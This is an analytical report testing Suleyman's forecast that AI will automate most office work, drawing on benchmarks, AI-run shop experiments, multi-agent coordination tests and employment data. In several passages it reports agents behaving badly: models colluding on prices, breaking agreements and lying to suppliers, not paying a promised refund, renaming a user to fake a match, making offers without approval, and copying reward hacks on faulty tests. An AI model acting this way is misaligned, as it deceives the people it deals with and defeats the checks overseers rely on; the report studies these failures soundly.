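The analogy also holds only if AI can learn other professions' work as readily as it learned programming, and there is reason to doubt that it can. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a problem, scores its answer and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With code, a computer can do the scoring by running tests on the program, so a model can practise millions of times without anyone reading its work. Patel, who trained as a lawyer, objected to Suleyman on Decoder that a judge doesn't validate a legal brief the way a computer validates code, and that the penalty for getting a brief wrong can be much worse than a crash.

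Suleyman wasn't persuaded, saying that a program that runs can still be hard to extend or maintain, and may not be the app the customer wanted. Models had to learn to avoid these faults too, he said, although no test measures them directly. He then cited conversation, which has no automatic check at all, but in which AI had reached "basically human-level performance" by learning from real use.

Patel asked how he measured that. Suleyman answered that his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than one his chief of staff could produce, and that hundreds of millions of people found chatbots useful. Patel objected that summarising email and supporting someone through a crisis are quite different skills. An executive's opinion of his own company's product is a weak measurement, but the chatbot example does show that a model can improve without automatic tests if enough people react to its answers.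 This works less well for law, because a client can't judge a legal argument as quickly as a restaurant recommendation, and may be happy with it for a year before a court rejects it.

His point about code quality is better, but the studies of programmers partly undermine it. Programmers sped up most at writing code that passes tests. The gains were smaller in reviewing code and deciding what to release, which depend more on judgement.

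In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) claim there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) published an update to METR's tests that included tasks requiring judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

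Models have also improved on the same tests. Newsroom America reports that METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A gap can widen while performance on both sides of it improves, so Kapoor and colleagues may be right about the chasm and Suleyman may still be right that models can learn judgement. However, the chasm casts doubt on his 18-month schedule.

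Inventing a new research method is also far more open-ended than most office work. Accounting is probably the closest of the four professions to programming, because a ledger has to match the bank statement and a computer can check whether it does. In law, software can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that the argument will persuade a judge. A marketing campaign can be measured by sales, but only after weeks, and many other things affect the figures. Project managers get the least useful feedback, because nobody can rerun a project with a different plan. If ease of checking matters as much as Patel suggests, accountants' tasks should be automated fairly soon after programmers', and project managers' tasks should be automated last.

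Developers can also work around the problem by paying professionals to write detailed marking schemes and training models against them. The rapid rise in scores on professional benchmarks during 2026 suggests that this works at least partly. This rise is perhaps the best support for Suleyman's premise, and better than the example of chat. As with Mercor's tasks, though, a model may improve more at meeting the marking scheme than at doing the job.

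### From a trend to a date

METR's time horizon is the trend most often used to put dates on AI's progress. METR found that the length of task models can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months among more recent models. Forecasters who extrapolated this trend have sometimes been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and her forecast already looked too low.

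But the confidence interval for that 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the uncertainty about this one existing model equals more than 14 months of progress, nearly as long as the 18 months in Suleyman's forecast. METR (2026) adds that its test tasks are self-contained, while most months-long work requires people to collaborate.

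A larger problem is that agents do much worse on the requests people give them than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. Benchmark scores implied that in September 2026 agents could complete, with an 80% success rate, tasks that take people 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Yet in the same month OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher several days.

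Both can be true because the intern's tasks are well defined, unlike many everyday requests. Employees may also bring agents their hardest problems, or ask for impossible things, an objection Naam discusses. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the difference. Still, a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or 28 months at the four-month rate. Anyone who uses benchmarks alone to predict when office work will be automated could therefore be off by more than two years.

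The trend could also get steeper if AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment that found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as before October 2025, probably largely because of AI's contribution. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI was more guarded about its own research, and thought overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

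By a rough calculation, whether AI meets Suleyman's deadline depends on how fast its time horizon doubles. The calculation starts from OpenAI's 12 minutes in September 2026 and targets five hours, OpenAI's estimate of the median length of a GDPval task. AI would reach that target in March 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, seven months after the deadline, and in June 2027 if it doubled every two months, before the deadline. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, which would make even the later date optimistic. Since these are 80% horizons, an agent that reached the target would still fail 20% of five-hour tasks.

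## Artificial capable intelligence

Time horizons and most benchmarks measure one task at a time. Suleyman prefers a milestone called artificial capable intelligence (ACI), which requires an AI to combine hundreds of tasks to produce a result, such as a profitable business. He has linked ACI to his February forecast, but the two require different capabilities.

### What the term means

In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), quoted in P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence*, Suleyman defined ACI as the point at which AI "can achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight". He placed it after today's AI and before "runaway 'superintelligence'". He gave his reasons in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), where he said he thought public debate had split between the AI already on people's phones and a speculative AGI, leaving out the systems that would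 come between them and transform the economy.

He also wanted to replace the Turing test, which the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge in that test exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. By 2023 chatbots could nearly pass, but this revealed little about what tasks they could complete. A milestone based on results also avoids the question of whether a machine is conscious. Suleyman still treats capability and consciousness as separate. In the December 2026 interview that Lichtenberg reported, he insisted that AI could not suffer, however good it became at its work.

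AGI is harder to define. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists eight approaches from a 2023 survey by Google DeepMind, including consciousness, human-level performance on cognitive tasks and the ability to do economically valuable work. The list also includes ACI, although Suleyman meant it as a stage before AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined the term and that there is no generally accepted test. This vagueness can have commercial consequences, because Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI have also used the term.

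Superintelligence goes further than either. According to Stellar Moments, Suleyman said in the February interview that other laboratories assume it will be "smarter than all of us put together" and probably very hard to control. His own "humanist" version would be more limited.

### How it relates to the February forecast

Suleyman gave the forecast of 12 to 18 months in answer to a question about AGI, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year*. This supports the reading that he was mainly predicting what AI would be able to do. In Stellar Moments' summary, he expected ACI to come first, then professional-grade AGI, and finally "organizational AGI", his term for coordinated teams of such systems.

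ACI could come before professional-grade AGI, even though it requires an AI to invent a product, negotiate contracts and sell enough to multiply its money, which sounds harder than reconciling a client's ledgers. ACI could require only one successful business, whereas professional-grade AGI has to handle most of what lawyers, accountants and others do every day.

ACI also allows more human help than the forecast does. In 2023 Suleyman called the AI "semi-autonomous" and expected a company using it to keep a small team of managers to "oversee, double-check, implement". Work that a manager double-checks is not fully automated, so a company could have ACI and still fall short of what he forecast for August 2027.

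### The modern Turing test

Suleyman's test for ACI is an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. His essay and an earlier report by Fortune (2023) imply roughly these steps:

1. The AI researches the market and designs an original product.
2. It finds a manufacturer and negotiates a contract.
3. It arranges storage and delivery.
4. It lists the product for sale online.
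5. It creates and runs the marketing campaigns.

A person may approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts, but the AI has to do the rest. In 2023 Suleyman thought the main technical obstacles were memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones and keeping them all directed towards it. He also thought there should probably be a pause before anyone released such a system.

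The target to "make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. A shop with a 10% profit margin would earn $100,000 on $1 million of sales, doubling its starting $100,000. To end with $1 million, it would need $9 million of sales. Suleyman's later wording suggests he meant profit. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quotes him asking for "a 10X return on investment".

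### When he expected AI to pass

Suleyman has given several timelines. In the 2023 essay, he thought something like this could be "as little as two years away". At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, he said AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, a news story that a reader reposted to a mailing list. *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a summary of his conversation on Diamandis's podcast, again gives two years.

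| Date of forecast | Time he allowed | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | "As little as two years" | None (mid-2025 at the earliest) |
| January 2024 | Within five years | January 2029 |
| December 2025 | Within two years | December 2027 |
| February 2026 (unconfirmed) | "This year" | December 2026 |

Stellar Moments is the only source for the last date. TechRadar connected the interview with ACI but mentioned neither the test nor a date for passing it, and Outlook Business left ACI out. The Stellar Moments summary is accurate on points that other outlets also covered, but it misspells the AI projects Clawdbot and Moltbook as "Claudebot" and "Maltbook", which suggests that its author worked from an automatic transcript. The remark is plausible because five weeks earlier Suleyman had called ACI the next big milestone he was watching for (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000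 & legally turn it into $1 million*), but this evidence is too weak to hold him to a 2026 deadline.

By early December 2026, no AI appeared to have passed the test as he described it. His other dates have not arrived yet, and they don't contradict one another, since the first was only the earliest he thought possible.

Suleyman may have been wrong about which abilities AI would develop first. In *Moonshots EP 216*, he expected science to be harder for AI than running a business, because science requires new knowledge. Yet in September 2026, according to AGI Society, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof but not a business plan.

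### Shops run by AI

In the best-known experiment, Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI-testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They named it Claudius. Under its instructions, which Willison reproduces in part in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit on goods from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work. It was good at finding unusual products, such as Dutch specialty foods, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value, according to The Decoder.

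In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and added shops in New York and London. It also gave Claudius a way to collect payment before ordering, and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the business became profitable, though The Decoder called the manager's results mixed. Anthropic changed the models, tools and management at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped most.

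In a similar experiment at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, which makes it easier to compare models. In the second version, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In a later contest between three models, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI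 models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the three models competed for the same customers.

These are real improvements, but even if Claude Opus 5's whole balance were profit, it would be about an eightieth of the $900,000 that Suleyman's test requires, and it took a simulated year instead of a few months. A single vending machine also limits how much anyone can sell. An agent that could open a thousand of them might do much better, or it might repeat the same mistake with each one.

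Tests with larger real businesses have started. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Andon Labs*, a news tracker from Distill Intelligence, reports that an agent called Mona, apparently the café's manager, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, or a little under $5,000. The tracker does not give a profit figure, but it notes that Mona lost money on one event in return for publicity.

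The most ambitious plan comes from Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders include two people who sold an earlier AI company to Microsoft. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reported in July that Skyfall wanted to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million. Its AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while people gradually withdrew, and would try to double revenue in six months. Skyfall does not appear to have published a result yet. Doubling revenue would be impressive but easier than passing Suleyman's test, because the business would already have a product and paying customers. A company can also double its revenue at a loss, for example by spending heavily on advertising.

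### Luck, fraud and signatures

A single pass could easily be luck. A fair bet that multiplies the stake by ten wins one time in ten. If 20 companies each gave an agent $100,000 and every agent simply placed such a bet, the chance that at least one of them would reach $1 million is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Suleyman's version of the test rules out casinos, but launching a new product can also be a gamble. If 20 agents tried and one succeeded, the public would probably hear about that one and not the other 19. Researchers could largely solve this by announcing every attempt in advance. If six or more of the 20 succeeded, luck would be unlikely to explain it, because agents making fair bets would do that well only about 1% of the time. The trial would put $2 million at risk.

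Metatrends argues that an AI has already passed the test. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey had built to post on X. The agent promoted a cryptocurrency named GOAT, whose total value rose above $800 million. The agent's own holdings rose from $50,000 to more than $1 million, a twentyfold gain and double what the test requires. But Truth Terminal designed no product and dealt with no manufacturer. It made its money by attracting attention to a speculative asset, and the gain is little evidence that it could have done the same again.

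An agent can also make money by cheating. In the contest between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). In the earlier simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and never paid it. The instructions are partly to blame, since Andon Labs has told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance. Still, we would expect a human manager with the same instructions to know that price-fixing is illegal.

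Suleyman seems to have seen the problem, because in his January 2026 post he required the agent to make its money "legally". This improves the test but makes it slower to judge, because customers may take months to demand refunds and regulators may take years to notice a cartel.

The need for a human signature is less of a problem. An AI can't own a company or a bank account in its own name because of the law, not because it lacks the ability. Payment is also getting easier. IBTimes UK's *Cloudflare Builds a Browser Only AI Agents Can Use* (2026) describes digital wallets that let agents shop with their users' money.

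The human approvals Suleyman allows matter much more. Suppose a person approves 45 of an agent's decisions and rejects five that would have bankrupted the business. The agent may have done nearly all the work, but the business survived because of the person's judgement. "Minimal oversight" has no agreed limit, so anyone who claims that an agent has passed the test should publish every decision that a person changed or refused.

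### What a pass would show about lawyers and accountants

Suleyman thought that passing the test would show that semi-autonomous AI could handle "vast portions of business activity". A pass would certainly be good evidence that an AI can pursue a goal for months while suppliers and customers react, which most professional benchmarks don't test. Project managers and marketers do similar work, and existing tests are weakest for those two professions.

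Passing the test would show much less about law and accounting. An entrepreneur can lose money on nine products and get rich from the tenth, but an accountant who gets nine sets of books wrong can't make up for it by doing the tenth well. The agent could also spend $5,000 of its budget on a human accountant and still pass. And it can choose a business that avoids complicated legal questions, whereas a lawyer has to deal with the problem the client brings.

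Failing the test wouldn't show much about these professions either. Very few lawyers or accountants could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, but that doesn't make them bad at their jobs. Suleyman's test, unlike Turing's, doesn't compare the machine with a person. AI could therefore take over most of an accountant's tasks by August 2027 without passing it.

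## AI agents that coordinate the work of an organisation

In the same interview, Suleyman said he also expected teams of AI agents to be able to run large institutions. TechFinitive's *Microsoft’s head of AI says office workers will be obsolete by 2026* quotes him as saying this was "coming into view in the next two or three years' time". Counting from the interview, that means between February 2028 and February 2029. The earlier date is six months after the deadline for his forecast about tasks.

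The second forecast is about running an institution, which includes work that people could still be doing if the first forecast came true. By August 2027, AI might review contracts, reconcile accounts and write to customers unaided, while people still choose which contract to review, pass the result to the next department and settle any disputes about it.

The wording of the second forecast is looser. "Coming into view" could mean that such teams are at work, or only that someone has a convincing prototype. TechSpot paraphrased the forecast as agents handling the workflows of large organisations more efficiently, which is much less than running an organisation. Suleyman also expected the agents to "seek input from humans", which full automation of a task doesn't allow. A bank whose agents made most everyday decisions and referred the rest to its managers could therefore fulfil the second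 forecast.

OpenAI's scale of AI progress, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, has a similar stage. Its five levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can help with invention) and organisations (AI that can do the work of an organisation). The top level doesn't require a team, so a single very capable system could reach it. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages: chatbots, agents that complete tasks from start to finish, and "organizational autonomy". The last stage is more demanding than Suleyman's forecast, because the agents must set the company's direction themselves and keep the company profitable.

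### One invoice dispute

Suppose a software company bills a customer $60,000 for a year's service. The customer pays $48,000 and says a salesperson promised a 20% discount by email. The sales, legal and finance departments each have an AI agent, and settling the remaining $12,000 requires all of the following:

1. Someone has to divide the goal. "Settle the dispute" becomes three questions: what the salesperson promised, whether the promise binds the company and how much the customer still owes. The sales agent has to go first, because the legal agent can't judge an email it hasn't seen.
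2. Each agent has to hand over its work with everything the next one needs. If the sales agent passes on only "customer claims a discount", without the email or the contract, the legal agent may answer the wrong question.
3. The agents need a shared memory, meaning a record they can all read and update. Without one, the finance agent may threaten the customer with debt collectors while the legal agent is still working.
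4. Permissions limit what each agent may see, promise and do. The sales agent may write to the customer but not offer a refund, and the finance agent may write off no more than $10,000 without approval.
5. Someone has to resolve conflicts. The contract allows changes only in a signed document, so the customer probably owes the full amount. The sales director would rather give way than lose a $60,000 renewal, and the finance director wants the money. More research won't settle this, so someone with authority over both has to choose.
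6. Someone has to notice errors. If the email was about a different order, the sales agent's mistake has spoiled everyone else's work, and the best time to find out is before the company writes off $12,000.
7. Someone has to answer for the result when an auditor asks why the company gave up the money. The company can replace an agent, but it can't discipline one or sue it.

Current AI can easily do most of the separate tasks here, such as finding an email, reading a clause or working out a balance. Even if it did all of them, a person might still have to pass the file between three agents.

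### Tests in simulated companies

Researchers mostly test coordination in simulated companies, where mistakes harm nobody. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a simulated software start-up with 175 tasks and colleagues played by a language model. The best agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. One agent asked a colleague whom it should meet next, was given a name, and then stopped as though it had finished. Another couldn't find the person it needed to question, so it renamed a different user to match. When both used GPT-4o, a system of several agents completed 4.0% of the tasks and a single agent completed 8.6%, partly because a helper agent often failed to pick up where it had left off.

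Those models are out of date, and agents now do simple office tasks far better. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent in 2024 completed 43% of the benchmark's tasks, and that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in 2026. Claude Fable 5 took a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks.

Scores are much lower when the work has to pass between agents. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most like the invoice dispute. Its simulated company has 11 agents in six departments, including approvers for finance, legal and procurement. Each agent can use only the systems its role allows, and has to ask another agent for anything else. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks. In multi-stage workflows it completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the whole workflows.

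These workflows typically have three stages, and a failure at one counts as a failure at all later ones. The half that failed must therefore have completed about 1.7 stages on average, so most of them failed at the last one. The last stage often consists of emailing people or arranging a meeting, and agents mixed up accounts or got the format wrong. They also handed over work without the document the next agent needed. Some agents that couldn't find a record they were meant to update created a new one. In the invoice dispute, this could leave the customer with two open cases and two different answers.

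Turing, a company that sells training data to AI developers, found a similar weakness in its own test. Models got the analysis right but then skipped the messages and tickets they were supposed to send.

Yu and colleagues tested models from spring 2026 or earlier. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in November. An agent works a simulated day in one of 60 occupations, among colleagues who have their own goals and authority. The tasks are technically easy, and the hard part is knowing whose approval to get, what to tell a customer and when to wait. The best agent, Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 50.0% in all three, so its results varied between attempts on about a third of the tasks.

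In one task, a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's programme. The agent updates the listings and tells the right people, but on two days out of three it also offers the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager has agreed. On one of those days it tries to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser has already read it. This is the same permissions problem as in the invoice dispute, and no later check can undo the offer.

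Across all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, 69.7% of the organisational ones and 61.3% of those requiring discretion or fairness. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals work the same days, and the average agent beat them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The researchers had kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, so the scores probably understate how agents would do on an ordinary day. Still, a company that plans to use the same agent in a thousand positions may need more discretion from it than from an employee.

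Reliability was also the weak point in other recent tests. *BizAgentBench* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and leaves protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%, but GPT-6 Sol's score fell to 40.0% when it had to succeed three times in a row. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) tried nine ways of building agents on four models, in simulations of consulting, supply chains and project planning, and found none that was reliable across all of them.

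These tests give agents a position or a task, but Zeng and colleagues' MiniCorp gives them a whole online retailer to run. The agents fill permanent roles, set prices, buy advertising and deal with the results of their decisions, while simulated competitors respond. They coordinated across roles and adapted to the market. They also kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns, but they had been given "explicit long-term strategic guidance". Suleyman's forecast allows for such guidance, but an institution that needs it isn't setting its own direction.

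### Agent teams in real companies

There is much less evidence from real organisations. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed nearly 550 American business leaders. 80% thought their organisation had mature capabilities in basic automation, but only 28% thought the same of automation combined with AI agents. Among those pursuing each approach, 45% expected basic automation to pay off within three years, but only 12% expected the combination to. The survey is now at least a year old, and agents have improved a lot since.

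Many of the agent teams now on sale divide up a single task instead of running a department. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists a Gemini Enterprise system, then in public preview, in which separate agents plan a search of company files, rewrite the query, retrieve documents, check whether those documents are sufficient and write the answer. The survey also includes a system with up to 30,000 agents, but they simulate a society rather than do an organisation's work.

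Anthropic is probably closer to Suleyman's forecast than most companies. Agents there already work many more hours than employees do, but people still do much of the coordination. AI has come closer to managing shops and a café by itself, but these businesses are tiny compared with a large institution.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A company can add agents to check other agents' work, but this helps much less if the agents copy one another's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy cheating, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass the test.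 In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

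The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump to 94% is far too large to dismiss. The reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, yet a third of the agents that saw the rejected cheats cheated anyway. The agents apparently learned from the record how to cheat as well as whether they would get away with it.

Agents that copy each other's cheating could greatly weaken a system of checks. As a rough example, suppose three agents must approve a payment, and each has a 7% chance of cheating. If they act independently, all three will cheat about once in 2,900 cases. If the second and third agents see the first one's cheating accepted and each copy it 94% of the time, all three will cheat about once in 16 cases.

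In the invoice dispute, the finance agent might avoid needing approval for a $12,000 write-off by splitting it into two of $6,000. If the software accepts both, other agents that read the record may do the same. This is only an extrapolation, because Vaid's tasks were all programming problems and he planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments.

Agents don't always copy a cheat they have seen accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one, although Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Warnings from honest agents also reduced copying. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, but the rate was 39% when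 a new agent took over with only their written notes, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. A shared memory helps agents coordinate but can also spread bad habits, so a company may want to limit what its agents can read about one another's work.

### Whether people will coordinate more or less

Coordination is largely office work done at a computer, such as writing emails, updating records, arranging meetings and chasing late replies. Project managers do a lot of this work, and Suleyman included them in his first forecast. If AI fully automates most of their tasks by August 2027, much of the coordination in large companies will be automated before the period covered by his second forecast begins.

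Agents could also make some coordination unnecessary. The invoice dispute passes through three departments partly because few people know sales, contract law and accounting well enough to settle it alone. One agent with access to all the files could answer all three questions without a handover. But companies also separate these roles to prevent fraud, so whoever promises a discount can't also approve it. Vaid's results suggest this reason applies to agents too.

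AI developers are also looking for ways to train agents in coordination. Records of how companies make decisions are scarce because they are private. Zeng and colleagues report that Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data, including emails and Teams messages, with a $10 million offer. Simulations are another source of training data. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) generated 406 tasks from 23 simulated organisations whose members delegate work to agents and review the results.

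The Irish Times put forward the opposing view, that people will have more coordination to do when output becomes easier to produce. For example, suppose a department produces 100 documents a week and 10 of them need a manager's decision. If agents raise output to 500 documents and reduce the share that needs a decision from 10% to 4%, the manager will have 20 decisions to make instead of 10. The manager will have fewer decisions than before only if the share drops below 2%.

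Early experience supports this view. AI gave Anthropic's employees more work to oversee. It did the same to the code reviewers that He and colleagues studied, though the reviewers' company soon automated much of the reviewing.

Agents will probably take over the clerical side of coordination, such as scheduling and record-keeping, well before they can decide whether keeping a customer is worth losing $12,000. Barres and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason reduced their failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%. A model's general capability also predicted most of its scores well (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), but only weakly predicted whether it would keep information confidential (0.30). Improving general capability may therefore not be enough to give companies agents they can trust with customers and secrets by 2028, and developers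 may have to train for discretion separately.

Suleyman expected the agents to ask for human input, so his second forecast could still hold if people end up making more decisions than before. That outcome would be harder to reconcile with his first forecast, at least for project managers.

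## What employment data show

If employers were already handing most office work over to AI, they might need fewer office workers, which would eventually show up in payroll records and government surveys. By late 2026, researchers had found no widespread job losses from AI. They did find that young people were struggling to get hired in the occupations where AI is most useful, but they disagreed about how much of this was due to AI.

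### Why headcounts are a poor test of the forecast

Suppose an accounting firm with 100 accountants automates 60% of their tasks from start to finish. Its prices fall, clients order more work, and it keeps all 100. A rival automates nothing but loses its largest client and lays off 20 people. Someone who saw only the headcounts would guess that the second firm was the one that had automated its work.

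Suleyman's forecast is about tasks, so employment data can test it only indirectly. Automation can raise employment as well as lower it, so steady employment is not evidence against him. Falling employment isn't much evidence for him either, unless researchers can rule out other causes, such as a recession. Output data can help them do that. Automation would be a likely explanation if a profession did as much work as before with a fifth fewer people, but weak demand would be more likely if the work shrank along with the staff.

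### How researchers score exposure

Most studies rank occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could speed up or is already being used for. The most common score is based on the tasks in O*NET, an American database that covers about 800 occupations. It uses Eloundou and colleagues' test of whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could do that, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built on it, and 0 otherwise. If an accountant spends equal time on four tasks that score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the job's exposure is the average, 0.625.

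Anthropic uses a second score, "observed exposure", which also depends on what people do with Claude. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if Claude does the task (automation) and half weight if Claude helps a person do it (augmentation). If people had Claude do the first of the accountant's four tasks, used its help with the second and never used it for the other two, the job would score about 37.5%. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%. Computing and mathematical jobs as a group score 33%, against 94% on Eloundou and colleagues' measure.

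Neither score is a prediction of job losses, and Eloundou and colleagues' ratings reflect the models of early 2023, before agents could do useful office work. Exposed workers also differ from everyone else in ways that make comparisons unreliable. In Anthropic's data, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. The unexposed group included cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Anything else that has hurt office workers more than people in those jobs since 2022 can therefore look like an effect of AI.

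### Total employment and the mix of occupations

The most recent detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Both figures are probably slightly too high because the sample excludes firms that closed, but they are far from a collapse in employment.

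Unemployment figures show a similar pattern. Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between their unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small rise among exposed workers could easily be due to chance. A white-collar slump as bad as the recession of 2007 to 2009 would raise the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%, which this method would detect. It can't reliably detect a rise of less than about one percentage point, or roughly 400,000 people in a quarter of the American workforce.

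The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the share in the occupations most at risk should shrink. The researchers who did this work reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the labour market was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. That period ended in the summer of 2025, before most office agents existed. The measure also doesn't capture change within an occupation, because an accountant whose software does 60% of the work still counts as one accountant.

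The latest monthly figures are weak, but they are a poor guide to AI's effect. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so the two can seem inconsistent. A change of 6,000 is also far smaller than the employer survey's margin of error.

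### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Layoff announcements seem more alarming. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). In the first 11 months of 2026, they blamed it for 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

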